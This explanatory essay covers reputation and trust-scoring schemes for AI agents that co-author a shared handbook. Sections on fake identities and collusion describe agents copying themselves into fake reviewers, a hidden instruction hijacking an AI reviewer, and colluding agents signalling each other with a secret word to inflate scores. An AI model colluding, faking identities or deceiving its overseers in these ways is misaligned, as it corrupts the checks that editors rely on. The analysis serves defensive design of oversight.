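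An endorsement in this registry belongs to a name, so it carries over when the owner sells the name or replaces the model behind it. Bryan recommends that endorsements for high-stakes purposes expire after at most 90 days, which limits how long an outdated one can mislead people. The proposal's extensive tests check that the software follows the rules, for instance that it rejects forged signatures and expired endorsements. They don't measure the quality of the agents that pass the software's checks.

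### One vendor's mixture

MolTrust, a company that sells trust scores for agents, combines several kinds of evidence. Its own undated description gives this formula for a score between 0 and 100:

score = 0.6 × direct + 0.3 × propagated + 0.1 × breadth + interaction bonus − 20 × Sybil penalty

The direct score is based on the endorsements an agent has received, and recent endorsements and those from credible endorsers count more. The propagated score is the average score of the endorsers. Breadth is 10 points for each field the agent has credentials in, up to 30, and the interaction bonus is 2 points for each recorded interaction, up to 10. The penalty applies when the agent appears to belong to a group of colluding accounts.

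The weights produce some odd results. After multiplication by 0.1, credentials in three fields add only 3 points, while five recorded interactions add 10, whether or not they went well. The endorsers' standing counts twice, once in the direct score and again in the propagated one. The propagated score doesn't depend on how strongly they endorsed the agent, so a lukewarm endorsement from a highly rated agent raises that score more than an enthusiastic one from an average agent.

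MolTrust argues that an agent with credentials in several fields is more trustworthy than one with deep credentials in only one. The fields it recognises include shopping, travel and fantasy sports line-ups. Credentials in all three might suggest that an agent has a genuine operator, but they would give H little reason to rely on the agent's chapter about solvents.

The company reports no comparison between its scores and the quality of agents' work, and its worked example doesn't match its formula. With a direct score of 78.5, a propagated score of 82.3, a breadth of 30, an interaction bonus of 6 and no penalty, the formula gives 80.8, but the page shows 85.0. The first seed, which starts with a score of 85, is MolTrust's own verification agent.

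## From the score of an agent to the reliability of a passage

The schemes so far rate agents, but H has to decide whether to print a particular passage, such as a sentence about storing solvents. Even a perfectly accurate score for D would only be an average over D's past work.

### An average applied to one case

Suppose A is right in 90 percent of its passages. If four fifths of the passages are routine and A gets 99 percent of those right, it gets only 54 percent of the difficult ones right. H would see the same score of 0.9 next to a simple definition and a difficult safety limit.

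Wikipedia offers some evidence of how well an author's record predicts whether a single edit will last. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) scored authors by how well their earlier edits had survived, then looked at what happened to their next ones. Among registered authors on the French Wikipedia, 23.9 percent of the edits by authors with low scores were short-lived, meaning that others soon undid most of the change, compared with 5.7 percent of all edits. A low score was therefore a warning sign, but authors with low scores made only 32.2 percent of the short-lived edits. The rest came from authors with higher scores, who did about 92 percent of the editing.

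The warning was also usually wrong, since about three quarters of the edits by low-scoring authors were not short-lived. Many of these authors were new. Wikipedia lets anyone register again under another name, so Adler and de Alfaro had to start newcomers near the bottom of the scale, together with proven offenders.

### A sentence with four authors

Many passages in a shared artefact have more than one author to rate. Suppose B writes "Store the solvent below 25 °C in a sealed container." D changes 25 to 35, C corrects a spelling mistake, and A deletes "in a sealed container".

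Averaging the four scores would give C's spelling correction as much influence as D's new temperature. Taking the lowest score would mark the sentence as doubtful even if a low-scoring agent had only fixed a comma. Rating the sentence by whoever wrote most of its words would give it B's score, although B made neither of the dangerous changes, and would ignore A's deletion, which left no words to rate.

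### WikiTrust: trust in words

WikiTrust, a program from the University of California, Santa Cruz, dealt with this by scoring every word of a Wikipedia article separately. It first needed scores for the authors, which it calculated from the article histories without asking anyone for ratings. An author who adds text earns credit from each of the next ten versions, except the author's own:

credit = constant × (share of the new words still present) × (number of new words)^0.6 × log(1 + reviser's reputation)

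Doubling the length of a contribution raises the credit by about half. A reviser with the highest possible reputation counts about a hundred times as much as a newcomer.

A second rule covers changes that add no text, such as moving paragraphs or removing vandalism. It compares the versions before and after the edit with a later version:

edit survival = (distance from before to later − distance from after to later) / (distance from before to after)

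Distance is roughly the number of words one must insert, delete, replace or move to turn one version into the other. The result is 1 if the later version fully keeps the edit and −1 if it fully undoes it. Adler and de Alfaro adjusted this formula to treat partly rewritten edits leniently and reversed edits harshly. Under the adjusted rule, a complete reversal lowers an author's reputation nearly nine times as much as complete preservation raises it.

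*Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content* (Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2008) describes how to use authors' reputations to give each word a score from 0 to 9. A new paragraph by an author with the top reputation of 9 starts at about 5.5. Whenever somebody edits another part of the page and leaves the paragraph unchanged, its words gain a fifth of the difference between their score and that reviser's reputation. Three revisers with a reputation of 9 would in turn raise the score to 6.2, 6.8 and 7.2. A reviser with a reputation of 5 would not change it, because nobody can raise a word above their own reputation. In a version designed to resist tampering, a reviser also can't raise the same word again until three others have done so.

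In the solvent sentence, D's "35" would get a score based on D's reputation, while B's surviving words would keep most of their score. WikiTrust also lowers the scores of the words on either side of a deletion, so A's cut would show in the scores. It would still miss an edit that changes the meaning of text far from it. If someone changed a table's heading from Fahrenheit to Celsius, every figure below it would be wrong, but most would keep their high scores.

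### When leaving text alone counts as an endorsement

WikiTrust's central assumption is that a reviser who leaves text unchanged has given it "an implicit vote of confidence". Ordinary editing therefore produces many endorsements, but the assumption only makes sense if the reviser read the text and would have corrected a mistake.

Suppose 90 percent of the passages in a chapter are correct. A reviser who reads all of them changes 60 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones. A passage left unchanged then has a 95.5 percent chance of being correct. If the reviser reads only one passage in ten, that chance is just 90.5 percent.

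AI agents may often be closer to the second case. A coding agent can replace a few lines of a file without opening the rest, and an agent told to fix one section may leave mistakes elsewhere because they are outside its task. Agents from one developer may also read a mistake and leave it uncorrected because they would make the same one. H could at least use the agents' logs to count only passages that a reviser opened.

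Adler and colleagues tried to account for the reviser's attention by giving extra trust to paragraphs that the reviser had changed. To their surprise, this hardly improved the results. They suspect that people mostly edit the parts of an article that others have just edited, and that little of the remaining text therefore had any trust left to gain.

They tested the word scores on 1,000 articles with at least 200 revisions each. Text in the lower half of the scale had a 33 percent chance of disappearing in the next version, compared with 1.9 percent for text in general. When they treated all authors as equally reputable, the 33 percent fell to 17.5 percent, so it mattered who had written and revised the text. The choice of author score may matter less. In the earlier study, counting an author's edits predicted short-lived edits almost as well as the full reputation formula, although Adler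 and de Alfaro expected people to make pointless edits if Wikipedia adopted that count.

These tests measured stability. Adler and colleagues did not compare the scores with the truth because truth was hard to define and would take much work to assess. A smaller check suggests that the difference between stability and truth matters. Seven volunteers rated 680 revisions of the Italian Wikipedia and judged 66 percent of the short-lived edits by low-scoring authors to be bad, but only 16 percent of those by other authors. Most of the short-lived edits by other authors were good and had disappeared for another reason, such as the article covering current events. A deleted passage in the handbook may likewise have been correct but out of place, and its author would still lose reputation.

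### Two claims about the same fact

A knowledge base raises a narrower problem, because two agents may enter different values for the same fact. In many systems the latest value simply replaces the earlier one. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, instead score each claim by a fixed formula, without asking a language model:

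score = (recency + evidence + trust) / 3

Recency starts at 1 and halves after a set time, 24 hours by default. Evidence depends mainly on the type of source: 0.90 for a database record, 0.75 for a document and 0.30 for an agent's bare claim. Trust is the share of the agent's past claims on the subject that an outside check found correct. An agent starts at 0.5 in every subject, and its trust drifts back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days. Other agents' opinions never change it, and the formula does not use an agent's stated confidence. If two conflicting claims score within 0.05 of each other, the program keeps both and marks the conflict as unresolved.

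Suppose A entered a solvent's flash point yesterday and cited a document. With trust of 0.9, A's claim scores (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.717. D, whose trust is 0.5, now enters a different figure. A bare claim from D would score 0.6 and lose. A claim citing a document would score 0.75, and the program would keep both figures. A claim citing a database record would score 0.8 and replace A's. Recency strongly affects these scores, though a flash point doesn't change overnight, so H would need to set a much longer half-life for facts of this kind.

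Jlassi and colleagues ran three tests, but one of them held trust at 0.5. In another, on rumours from Twitter, the gain in accuracy was so small that it could be due to chance. The clearest evidence about trust comes from the remaining test, which used 3,456 artificial cases. In the table below, a wrong overwrite is a case where one of the claims was correct but the program chose another.

| Rule | Cases decided | Correct when decided | Wrong overwrites, as a share of decided cases |
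|---|---|---|---|
| Latest claim wins | 96.6% | 58.8% | 23.3% |
| Evidence alone | 83.7% | 57.7% | 24.2% |
| Trust alone | 54.0% | 64.0% | 13.3% |
| Full formula with trust fixed at 0.5 | 32.6% | 63.2% | 15.5% |
| Full formula | 57.7% | 69.2% | 12.7% |

Adding real trust scores let the program decide many more cases and made its decisions more accurate. But it got only 39.9 percent of all cases right, compared with 56.8 percent for simply accepting the latest claim, because it left so many undecided. This may still suit an editor who can settle the remaining conflicts by hand. The researchers also built the artificial data so that sources differed in reliability, which is when a track record helps most.

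### How many checks stand behind a score

In ordinary conflicts, the program uses the plain share of correct claims. A new agent therefore jumps from 0.5 to 1.0 after a single correct claim. For high-stakes decisions, Jlassi and colleagues use a more cautious figure, the lower end of the Wilson 95 percent interval, which is a range of plausible values for the agent's true success rate:

lower bound = (p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

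Here p is the share of checks the agent passed, n is the number of checks, and z is 1.96. An agent that passed 9 of 10 checks gets

(0.9 + 0.192 − 0.267) / 1.384 = 0.596

and an agent that passed 90 of 100 gets

(0.9 + 0.019 − 0.062) / 1.038 = 0.826

Both were right 90 percent of the time, but a gate set at 0.8 would admit only the second. A new agent would need 16 passes and no failures to be admitted.

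The bound assumes that the checks are independent and representative of the agent's work. If a hundred passages from one chapter all depend on the same source, they count as far fewer than a hundred independent checks. The bound also describes only the agent's average reliability, so even if 10,000 checks brought it close to 0.9, about one passage in ten would still be wrong.

### Weighting votes

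A score can serve as a weight when several agents answer the same question, but adding up the scores for each answer can pick the less likely one. Suppose A is right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and two other agents are each right 70 percent of the time. If A answers yes and the others answer no, the scores add up to 0.9 for yes and 1.4 for no. But if the agents err independently, the odds of yes to no are 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 to 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, so yes has a 62 percent chance of being right. H could not do this calculation with EigenTrust's scores, because they aren't probabilities.

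Another danger is that a few malicious agents with high weights can outvote a correct majority. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ten agents have to find the centre of a circle. Seven give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records answer (3, 1). If each malicious agent has a weight of 0.9 and each of the others 0.3, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.1.

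MiniRep checks each agent's current answer and adjusts the agent's historical weight accordingly. The check combines the answer's agreement with the other answers, a small language model's assessment, and signs of manipulation, such as an attempt to override instructions. MiniRep also caps the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, then selects seven of the ten agents to vote.

On 100 competition mathematics problems, MiniRep averaged 66.75 percent without an attack and 61.95 percent with three malicious agents. The best of seven other methods scored 59.25 and 54.37 percent. On programming tasks, MiniRep scored slightly lower than the best alternative without an attack (77.75 versus 79.50 percent) and practically the same under attack. Zhang and colleagues compared only complete methods, so it isn't clear whether the check, the cap or the history produced the gain in mathematics.

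The results for the simpler methods may be more informative about scores. Without an attack, a plain majority vote was the best alternative in both mathematics and programming. It beat four established reputation systems, including EigenTrust, so weighting votes by past performance alone did not help. Under attack, a reputation system did better than the plain vote in both subjects.

MiniRep is meant for debates, but the agents in these tests never debated. Every method received the same stored answers, so a malicious agent could not persuade anyone. MiniRep also uses its own checks, without an answer key, to build an agent's history, so a plausible mistake can improve the record of the agent that made it.

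### Choosing and excluding agents

Weighting helps little when only one agent has written a chapter, because H can't include the chapter in proportion to that agent's score. But H can use scores to decide which agents get to write.

In *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), agents rate each other's solutions, and ratings from agents with better reputations carry more weight. An agent gains reputation if its weighted rating reaches a threshold and otherwise loses some. The program then picks a small team for the next task by reputation and cost, with a bonus for agents it has rarely tried. Teams of three chosen from 18 agents solved 92.9 percent of a set of programming tasks, compared with 88.3 percent for the best competing system.

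This was an easy test of reputation because each agent's prompt set how good its answers would be, which makes an agent's record an unusually good predictor of its next answer. All 18 agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and were told to show low, medium or high ability. The low-ability prompts asked for mostly incorrect answers.

The published penalty also does the opposite of what Lou and colleagues say they intended. An agent loses reputation in proportion to its rating, so an agent with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.025 for a rating of 0.5 but only 0.005 for a rating of 0.1. Agents with a reputation above 0.9 are also exempt from further reputation checks, which would help an attacker that behaves well until its reputation passes 0.9.

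How much harm one bad agent can do depends on how the group uses its work. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to a group of five. In one system, a router sent each question to a single model. The system's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 73.8 to 26.0 percent when the researchers made the sixth model malicious by altering its internal activations. In a debate, where the models could see each other's answers, the same malicious model had no noticeable effect (accuracy was 65.3 percent before and 65.9 percent after). An editor who gives each chapter to one agent is doing what the router did.

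Yang and colleagues then had an outside judge score the models' first answers and exclude the worst, which brought the router back to 75.0 percent. Across all the systems and tasks tested, the remedies restored 95.3 percent of the original performance on average, but only about 89 percent on a test of whether models refuse requests they should refuse. Remedies with an outside judge did better overall than those without one, mostly because of the routers, where the alternative was to fall back on another highly ranked model. In debates, the models' own votes on whom to exclude worked about as well as the judge.

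Like MiniRep's check, these judges looked at current answers instead of past records. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent instead keeps a running estimate of how reliable its peers are and cuts off those it considers malicious. Any such cut-off also removes good work. On the French Wikipedia, blocking the low-scoring authors would have prevented about a third of the short-lived edits, but roughly three in four of the blocked edits would not have been short-lived.

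### Deciding what to check first

A mistaken score does less harm if H uses it only to decide which passages to check. Suppose the handbook has 1,000 passages. Stronger agents wrote 800 of them and are right 95 percent of the time, and weaker agents wrote 200 and are right 80 percent of the time. Each group made 40 mistakes. Excluding the weaker agents would remove 40 mistakes and 160 good passages. If H has time to check 200 passages carefully and checks the weaker agents' passages, H finds the same 40 mistakes and keeps the good passages. Checking 200 passages at random would find about 16 mistakes.

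WikiTrust's word scores would be well suited to helping an editor choose what to check, because they rate particular words and not just authors. In the test on 1,000 articles, text in the lower half of the scale made up 3.4 percent of all text but 66 percent of the text that revisers later deleted. The 66 percent figure gives little weight to deletions that others soon reversed. An editor who read only that 3.4 percent would have seen most of what revisers later deleted, though not necessarily most of what was false.

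The order of checks should also depend on the harm a mistake could do. If H considers a wrong safety limit a hundred times worse than a wrong date, a limit with a 5 percent chance of being wrong should be checked before a date with a 20 percent chance.

If H spent every check on low-scoring agents, H would never find the other 40 mistakes or notice if a strong agent got worse. H could instead set aside 40 of the 200 checks for randomly chosen passages by the stronger agents. H would then find 34 mistakes on average instead of 40, but would have fresh evidence about the stronger agents, whose scores would otherwise go unchecked.

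## Endorsers who lie: fake identities and collusion

The fourth premise is that endorsers report honestly. An attacker who controls some endorsements controls part of the score, and the easiest way to get favourable endorsements is to create fake endorsers.

### One operator with many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) uses the term "Sybil attack" for one party presenting itself under several identities. Many peer-to-peer systems store a file with several peers in case one of them fails or cheats. If one party runs all those peers under different names, the extra copies don't protect against that party failing or cheating. Similarly, if H asks for three reviews of a chapter and one operator runs all three reviewers, H may get the same opinion three times.

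Software agents make this attack easier because they can be copied. Someone who wanted fifty fake reviewers once had to write fifty plausible sets of reviews. Now an operator can start the same program fifty times, give each copy its own key and instructions, and have the copies review chapters competently until it is time to praise a bad one. H won't find such fakes by looking for empty accounts. Job records like those in Hori's proposal may be even easier to fake, because two copies can hire each other a thousand times and sign every job as a success. *Sybil-resistant trust mechanisms in distributed systems* (Otte, 2016) describes a similar weakness in Tribler, a file-sharing program, where a participant may exist only because another one claims to have dealt with it.

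H can do little to stop fake identities by testing whether agents are separate, for example by having them all solve hard puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proves that an attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants. A company with a data centre could pass as many more. If H tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine to create any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't help either. If H admits anyone vouched for by three members, three fakes can bring in an unlimited number of others.

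Douceur concludes that a large system can't rule out Sybil attacks without a trusted authority that certifies identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. The editor of a small handbook can act as that authority by finding out who operates each agent and counting each operator once. This is much harder in an open-source project that accepts patches from anybody.

Levien (2004) is more optimistic in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, and argues that attacks on weak schemes don't prove that a central identity service is necessary. If trust is calculated from a trusted seed, fake identities gain nothing until a real person endorses one of them. The defence then depends on how many real endorsers an attacker has to win over.

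### Capturing or fooling the endorsers

Levien and Aiken calculated this number for two kinds of attack. In a node attack, the attacker takes full control of an endorser, for instance by stealing a secret key, and can issue any statement in its name. A hidden instruction that takes over an AI reviewer would be an attack of this kind. In an edge attack, the attacker only tricks an endorser into trusting the wrong party as a judge of others, as a fake reviewer would if it won A's trust with careful reviews.

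Suppose every participant has d endorsers, and users want to accept nearly all honest participants. Then no scheme can withstand a node attack on d well-chosen endorsers:

1. The attacker picks a participant whom most users accept.
2. The attacker captures all d of that participant's endorsers.
3. The captured endorsers withdraw their endorsements and give the same ones to a fake.

The trust graph now has the same shape as before, with the fake in the honest participant's place. A scheme that scores participants only by the graph's shape must give the fake the score the honest participant had, so everyone who accepted the honest participant now accepts the fake.

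In an edge attack, the attacker has to create a fake double of each of the d endorsers, then trick those who endorsed the originals into endorsing the doubles. Each original has d endorsers, so the attacker may have to fool as many as d² of them. The number is lower if the originals share endorsers, so Levien and Aiken write it as αd² and expect α to be between 0.5 and 1.

They then compared several schemes with these theoretical limits.

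| Scheme | Endorsers to capture in a node attack | Endorsers to fool in an edge attack | False endorsements needed in an edge attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maurer | 1 | 1 | d |
| Reiter and Stubblebine | d | d | d |
| Maximum flow | d | d | d |
| Maximum flow, tuned against edge attacks | d | αd² | αd² |
| Best possible | d | αd² | αd² |

The shortest-path scheme uses only the length of the shortest chain, so a single false endorsement can defeat it. Ueli Maurer's scheme resembles the probability calculation that H used for the two chains to D. It gives credit for separate links even when they all pass through the same agent, so capturing that agent may be enough to defeat it.

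Michael Reiter and Stuart Stubblebine count the chains, up to a maximum length, that share no intermediate agent. Levien and Aiken argue that the maximum length doesn't improve security, because it leaves fewer chains to count. Users who still want to accept most honest participants then have to require fewer chains, so an attacker needs fewer too.

The maximum-flow scheme treats trust as a flow, as GFTrust does, but it limits how much can pass through each agent instead of each link. A target needs one unit of trust, so if no agent can carry more than 1/d, at least d agents have to take part. Agents the user has endorsed have a higher limit, because there may be fewer than d of them. In one example with d = 3, the user has endorsed two agents, which can each carry half a unit, while all the others can carry a third. An attacker who captures only two agents succeeds only if they are the two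 the user endorsed.

With ten endorsers per participant and α at 0.5, an attacker would have to capture 10 endorsers or fool 50. But many real graphs have far fewer endorsers per participant. In the well-connected part of PGP's graph, about 35 percent of keys had only one certifier, so users had to reject those keys or depend on a single certifier. The handbook has the same problem because both routes to D pass through A. An attacker needs to capture only A to put a fake in D's place.

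These limits also depend on the number of endorsers an attacker takes over, regardless of the effort required. Stealing ten people's keys usually takes ten thefts, but a hidden instruction that takes over one AI reviewer may work on every reviewer with the same underlying model. A single attack could then take over ten endorsers from one developer.

### Advogato's limit on fakes

Once an attacker has captured enough endorsers to get one fake accepted, those endorsers can endorse any number of other fakes in the same way. Levien therefore stopped trying to keep every fake out and tried to limit how many get in. Advogato, a site for free-software developers, used this approach from its launch in 1999.

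The calculation evaluates all accounts at once. The seed starts with a fixed supply of trust. Every accepted account uses up one unit and passes the rest on to the accounts it has endorsed. Each account also has a capacity, the most trust it can receive, which falls with distance from the seed. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) reports that Advogato set the capacity at 800 for the seed, 200 for accounts one or two links away, and 50 for those three links away. A program finds the flow that uses up the most units and accepts every account that received a unit.

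Suppose the handbook used this scheme with a capacity of 6 for H, 3 each for A and C, and 1 for each of the other agents. H keeps one unit and passes on five. Three go to A, which keeps one and passes one each to B and D. The other two go to C, which keeps one and passes one to E, so H accepts all five agents. Suppose somebody then tricks C into endorsing a thousand fakes. C can receive at most three units and keeps one, so H accepts at most two fakes. But each fake takes the place of a real agent, because H has only five units to pass on.

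The general limit is

accepted fakes ≤ sum of (capacity − 1) over all fooled accounts

Here, a fooled account is an honest account that has endorsed a fake one. Trust can reach the fakes only through fooled accounts, so it makes no difference how many fakes there are or how they endorse each other.

Levien reports that Advogato, with over 1,000 active accounts, had very little spam or abuse, which is encouraging but anecdotal. However, the scheme couldn't stop people from endorsing carelessly. Somebody registered the name "rms", the initials of the free-software pioneer Richard Stallman, and 288 users certified the account at the highest level, although it wasn't Stallman's. One of them was fairly sure it was fake, but thought Stallman deserved the honour anyway. In *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics* (2009), Levien concluded that such schemes work well only if their assumptions match how the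 real system works.

### Ruderman's counterexample

Ruderman found a gap in the proof of Advogato's limit. The limit depends on the capacities of the fooled accounts after the attack, and the attack can raise those capacities.

Suppose capacities fall from 400 to 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1 with each further link, and fooling an account costs as much as its capacity. The attacker fools one account with a capacity of 400 and 400 remote accounts with a capacity of 1, at a total cost of 800. At most 399 fakes should get in, because the remote accounts have nothing to pass on. But the expensive account has endorsed one of the attacker's accounts, which now endorses all the remote ones. This puts them two links from the expensive account and raises their capacity to 25. The limit becomes

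400 × 24 + 1 × 399 = 9,999

An attacker might not get close to this number. The expensive account can pass on only 399 units, so most of the trust would have to reach the remote accounts through other honest endorsements, and the seed would need a large enough supply. Still, the counterexample shows that the proof doesn't guarantee that the number of fakes stays in proportion to the cost of the attack.

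Matt Brubeck objected in a comment on Ruderman's blog post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, that an attacker can influence what people think of the attacker's own accounts, but not what they think of other people's. If fooled accounts endorse only fakes, Brubeck argued, Levien's proof holds. Ruderman replied that one of the attacker's accounts can endorse the remote ones, so the expensive account doesn't have to. This makes the attack at most four times as expensive, and Brubeck accepted the point. Levien's thesis also assumes that an attacker may control endorsements from bad accounts to good ones, which is all the attack needs.

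Ruderman prefers PageRank with a seed, which has a limit based on scores before the attack:

total score of all fakes ≤ (1/a − 1) × (earlier total score of the fooled participants)

Here a is the share of trust that returns to the seed in each round, as in EigenTrust. In the handbook, where a is 0.2, the fakes can get at most four times the score that the fooled agents had.

Suppose C, which scored 0.146, endorses a fake as strongly as it endorses E, and that fake and a second one endorse only each other. The limit on the fakes' total score is 0.584, but they get 0.132 and 0.105, or 0.237 together, while D drops to 0.096 and E drops from 0.117 to 0.047. Adding more fakes to the ring would only divide the same 0.237 among more of them. Still, a single mistaken endorsement has put two fakes ahead of D and E. Increasing a would lower the limit but also make the scores depend more on H's own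 ratings.

### Why such schemes need a seed

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if relabelling the participants doesn't change their scores, so only the pattern of endorsements counts (Traupman). It is Sybil-proof if nobody can gain by creating fake identities.

Ruderman argued that symmetry makes a scoring function vulnerable to fake identities. An attacker can create a double of every participant and copy every endorsement among the doubles. The graph then has two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give each double the same score as its original. One of the attacker's identities therefore scores as high as the best honest participant, even though no real participant has endorsed it.

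Starting all trust from a seed, H, breaks the symmetry. If no one in H's half of the graph endorses a double, every double scores zero. The seed has to be someone the users trust for reasons outside the graph, such as the editor.

A seed alone doesn't make a trust function Sybil-proof. EigenTrust has one, and the two fakes in the example still gained by endorsing each other. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) reports that Cheng and Friedman showed certain asymmetric functions to be Sybil-proof.

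One way to prevent an agent from raising its own score with fakes is to score each agent by its strongest single chain from H. If H multiplies the weights along the chain, E scores 0.56. Any chain from H to one of E's fakes has to pass through E, so the fakes can't raise E's score or exceed it. But E could give full endorsements to a thousand fakes, and each would also score 0.56. If H let every agent above 0.5 vote on a disputed passage, E would win every vote. This scoring method also does badly by Levien and Aiken's standard, because capturing one endorser can be enough to defeat it. H therefore has to decide whether the main danger is inflated scores, captured endorsers or the number of fakes.

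### A secret word

Agents may also collude without an attacker inventing identities. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents from one developer had coordinated with each other.

Chang and colleagues tested collusion in the 2025 version of EigenBench. The judges don't see who wrote an answer, but colluders can recognize each other's answers by a secret signal. The researchers told a persona to use the word "plebeian" in every answer and to prefer any answer that contained it. If both answers or neither contained the word, the persona was to judge them by the normal criteria. The test began with three other personas (neutral, corporate and Taoist) on GPT-4.1 Mini, and the researchers added one to five identical colluders.

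The colluders' scores rose quickly as their number grew. The original personas' scores hardly changed, even when the colluders were in the majority, but the way the runs were compared would hide a loss of trust shared by all three originals. The researchers "pinned" the originals' scores, meaning they rescaled them to keep their average constant. For example, if the originals start with trust shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and five colluders then take 80 percent of all trust, the originals' shares fall to 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05. Rescaling returns them to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

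The pinned scores can therefore only show whether collusion changed how the originals compare with each other. There was little reason to expect a change, because the colluders had instructions to judge two originals fairly. An editor who gives chapters to the highest-scoring agents needs to know whether colluders would outscore the honest ones, which the pinned scores can't show.

Chang and colleagues noticed that the colluders didn't always follow the instruction to prefer each other's answers. They expect that with a more forceful prompt, the colluders would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority. The test also used no seeds, which EigenTrust relied on to break up its simulated collectives.

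### Penalties for the endorsers

In most of these schemes, an endorser loses nothing when an agent it has praised turns out to be bad. Search engines offer a precedent for changing this. Ruderman mentions a common belief that Google penalises websites that link to known spam. Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, propose a scheme called RepuLink, which sends penalties back along the chain of endorsements:

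penalty = γEs + γ²E²s + γ³E³s + …

Here s lists how badly each agent has failed, on a scale from 0 to almost 1, and E is the table of endorsement shares. When an agent fails, its direct endorsers receive the largest penalty. Those who endorsed the endorsers receive a smaller one, because γ shrinks the penalty with each link, just as it shrinks trust in path decay.

Suppose D's chapter is bad, and D's failure value and γ are both 0.5. B gave all its trust to D, so B's penalty is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. A gave half its trust to D and half to B, so its penalty is 0.125 for endorsing D and 0.063 for endorsing B, or 0.188 in total. H's penalty is 0.05, and C and E have no penalty. A's penalty is smaller than B's, although A endorsed both D and D's other supporter, because A divided its trust between them. An endorser could reduce its risk further by also endorsing many harmless agents.

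RepuLink also reduces the weight of every endorsement that D has received. But it then converts the weights back into shares, so B, which has endorsed nobody else, still gives all its trust to D.

The scheme rewards endorsers of successful agents with a similar formula. Wu and Konstantinidis simulated three participants that each received positive ratings 60 percent of the time. Everyone started with a score of 0.8. The one that endorsed a well-behaved participant rose to about 0.87, and the one that endorsed a badly behaved participant fell to about 0.60. The third endorsed nobody, as a comparison. Their own work was equally good, so an editor who saw only the final scores could mistake good judgement about whom to endorse for good work.

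They also tested RepuLink on ratings from two Bitcoin trading sites, with endorsements taken from Epinions. On one site, it ranked a high-reputation user above a low-reputation one 81 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best competing method. But the researchers based the reputation labels on users' ratings and endorsement counts, so colluders who rated and endorsed each other could have counted as reputable.

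Wu and Konstantinidis leave resistance to malicious users to future research. Their formula for s adds up all the complaints about an agent, regardless of who made them. An attacker with a thousand fake accounts could complain about a good chapter by D, and A and B would lose reputation for having endorsed it.

Penalties also work only against participants who can't easily start again. RepuLink keeps an agent's record after it leaves, so it can't return under the same name with a clean one. But its operator can start another copy under a new name. An honest endorser with a long record has more to lose, and it gets the same penalty for overlooking D's mistake as for lying about it.

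## Honest endorsers who make the same mistakes

Suppose D writes that a solvent's flash point is 31 °C when it is really 13 °C, and A approves the passage. A may know the correct figure and approve the wrong one anyway, like the colluders in the previous section. But A may also be sincere. It may find D's text more convincing than another reviewer would because a closely related model wrote it, or it may believe the wrong figure too because both models learned it from the same data.

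Family preference is the support a judge gives to work from its own model family beyond what the work's quality justifies. (A model family is a set of models from one developer or built on one base model.) Error correlation is how much more often two agents are wrong on the same cases than they would be by chance. Either can break the fifth premise, that endorsers err independently, even when every endorser is honest. Limits on fake identities don't help, because A has only one identity.

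Family preference raises A's ratings of all D's passages, sound or faulty, whereas a shared error makes A miss only the mistakes it would make itself. H can sometimes tell the two apart by asking A for the flash point without showing it D's chapter. If A answers 31 °C, it shares D's mistake. If it answers 13 °C, it was careless, biased or dishonest when it approved the passage.

### What a second approval is worth

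Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 10 percent of passages. The chance that both misjudge the same passage is

e² + r × e × (1 − e)

where e is the error rate and r is the error correlation. If the reviewers err independently, r is 0 and both are wrong in 1 percent of cases. With r at 0.6, both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4 percent of cases. With r at 1, they always err together, and the second reviewer is useless.

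If 80 percent of the passages are correct to begin with, H should put the chance that a passage is wrong at 2.7 percent after one approval. A second, independent approval cuts that to 0.3 percent. With r at 0.6, the second approval cuts it only to 1.8 percent, assuming the same correlation on correct and faulty passages.

In the handbook, D's score of 0.883 already allows for the two chains that overlap at A, but it still assumes that A and B judge D independently. If their errors about D have a correlation of 0.6, the score becomes

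0.9 × (1 − (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.064)) = 0.839

The inner bracket is the chance that A is wrong about D and the route through B also fails, either because A is wrong about B too or because B makes the same mistake about D as A. If B merely repeats A, the 0.064 becomes 0.1 and D's score falls to 0.81, the same as if B had never reviewed D. The trust graph has the same arrows and weights in all three cases.

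### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake, using data from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models answering 14,042. For every pair of models, the paper took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong option.

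Each Helm question has three wrong options, so random choice would produce a match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

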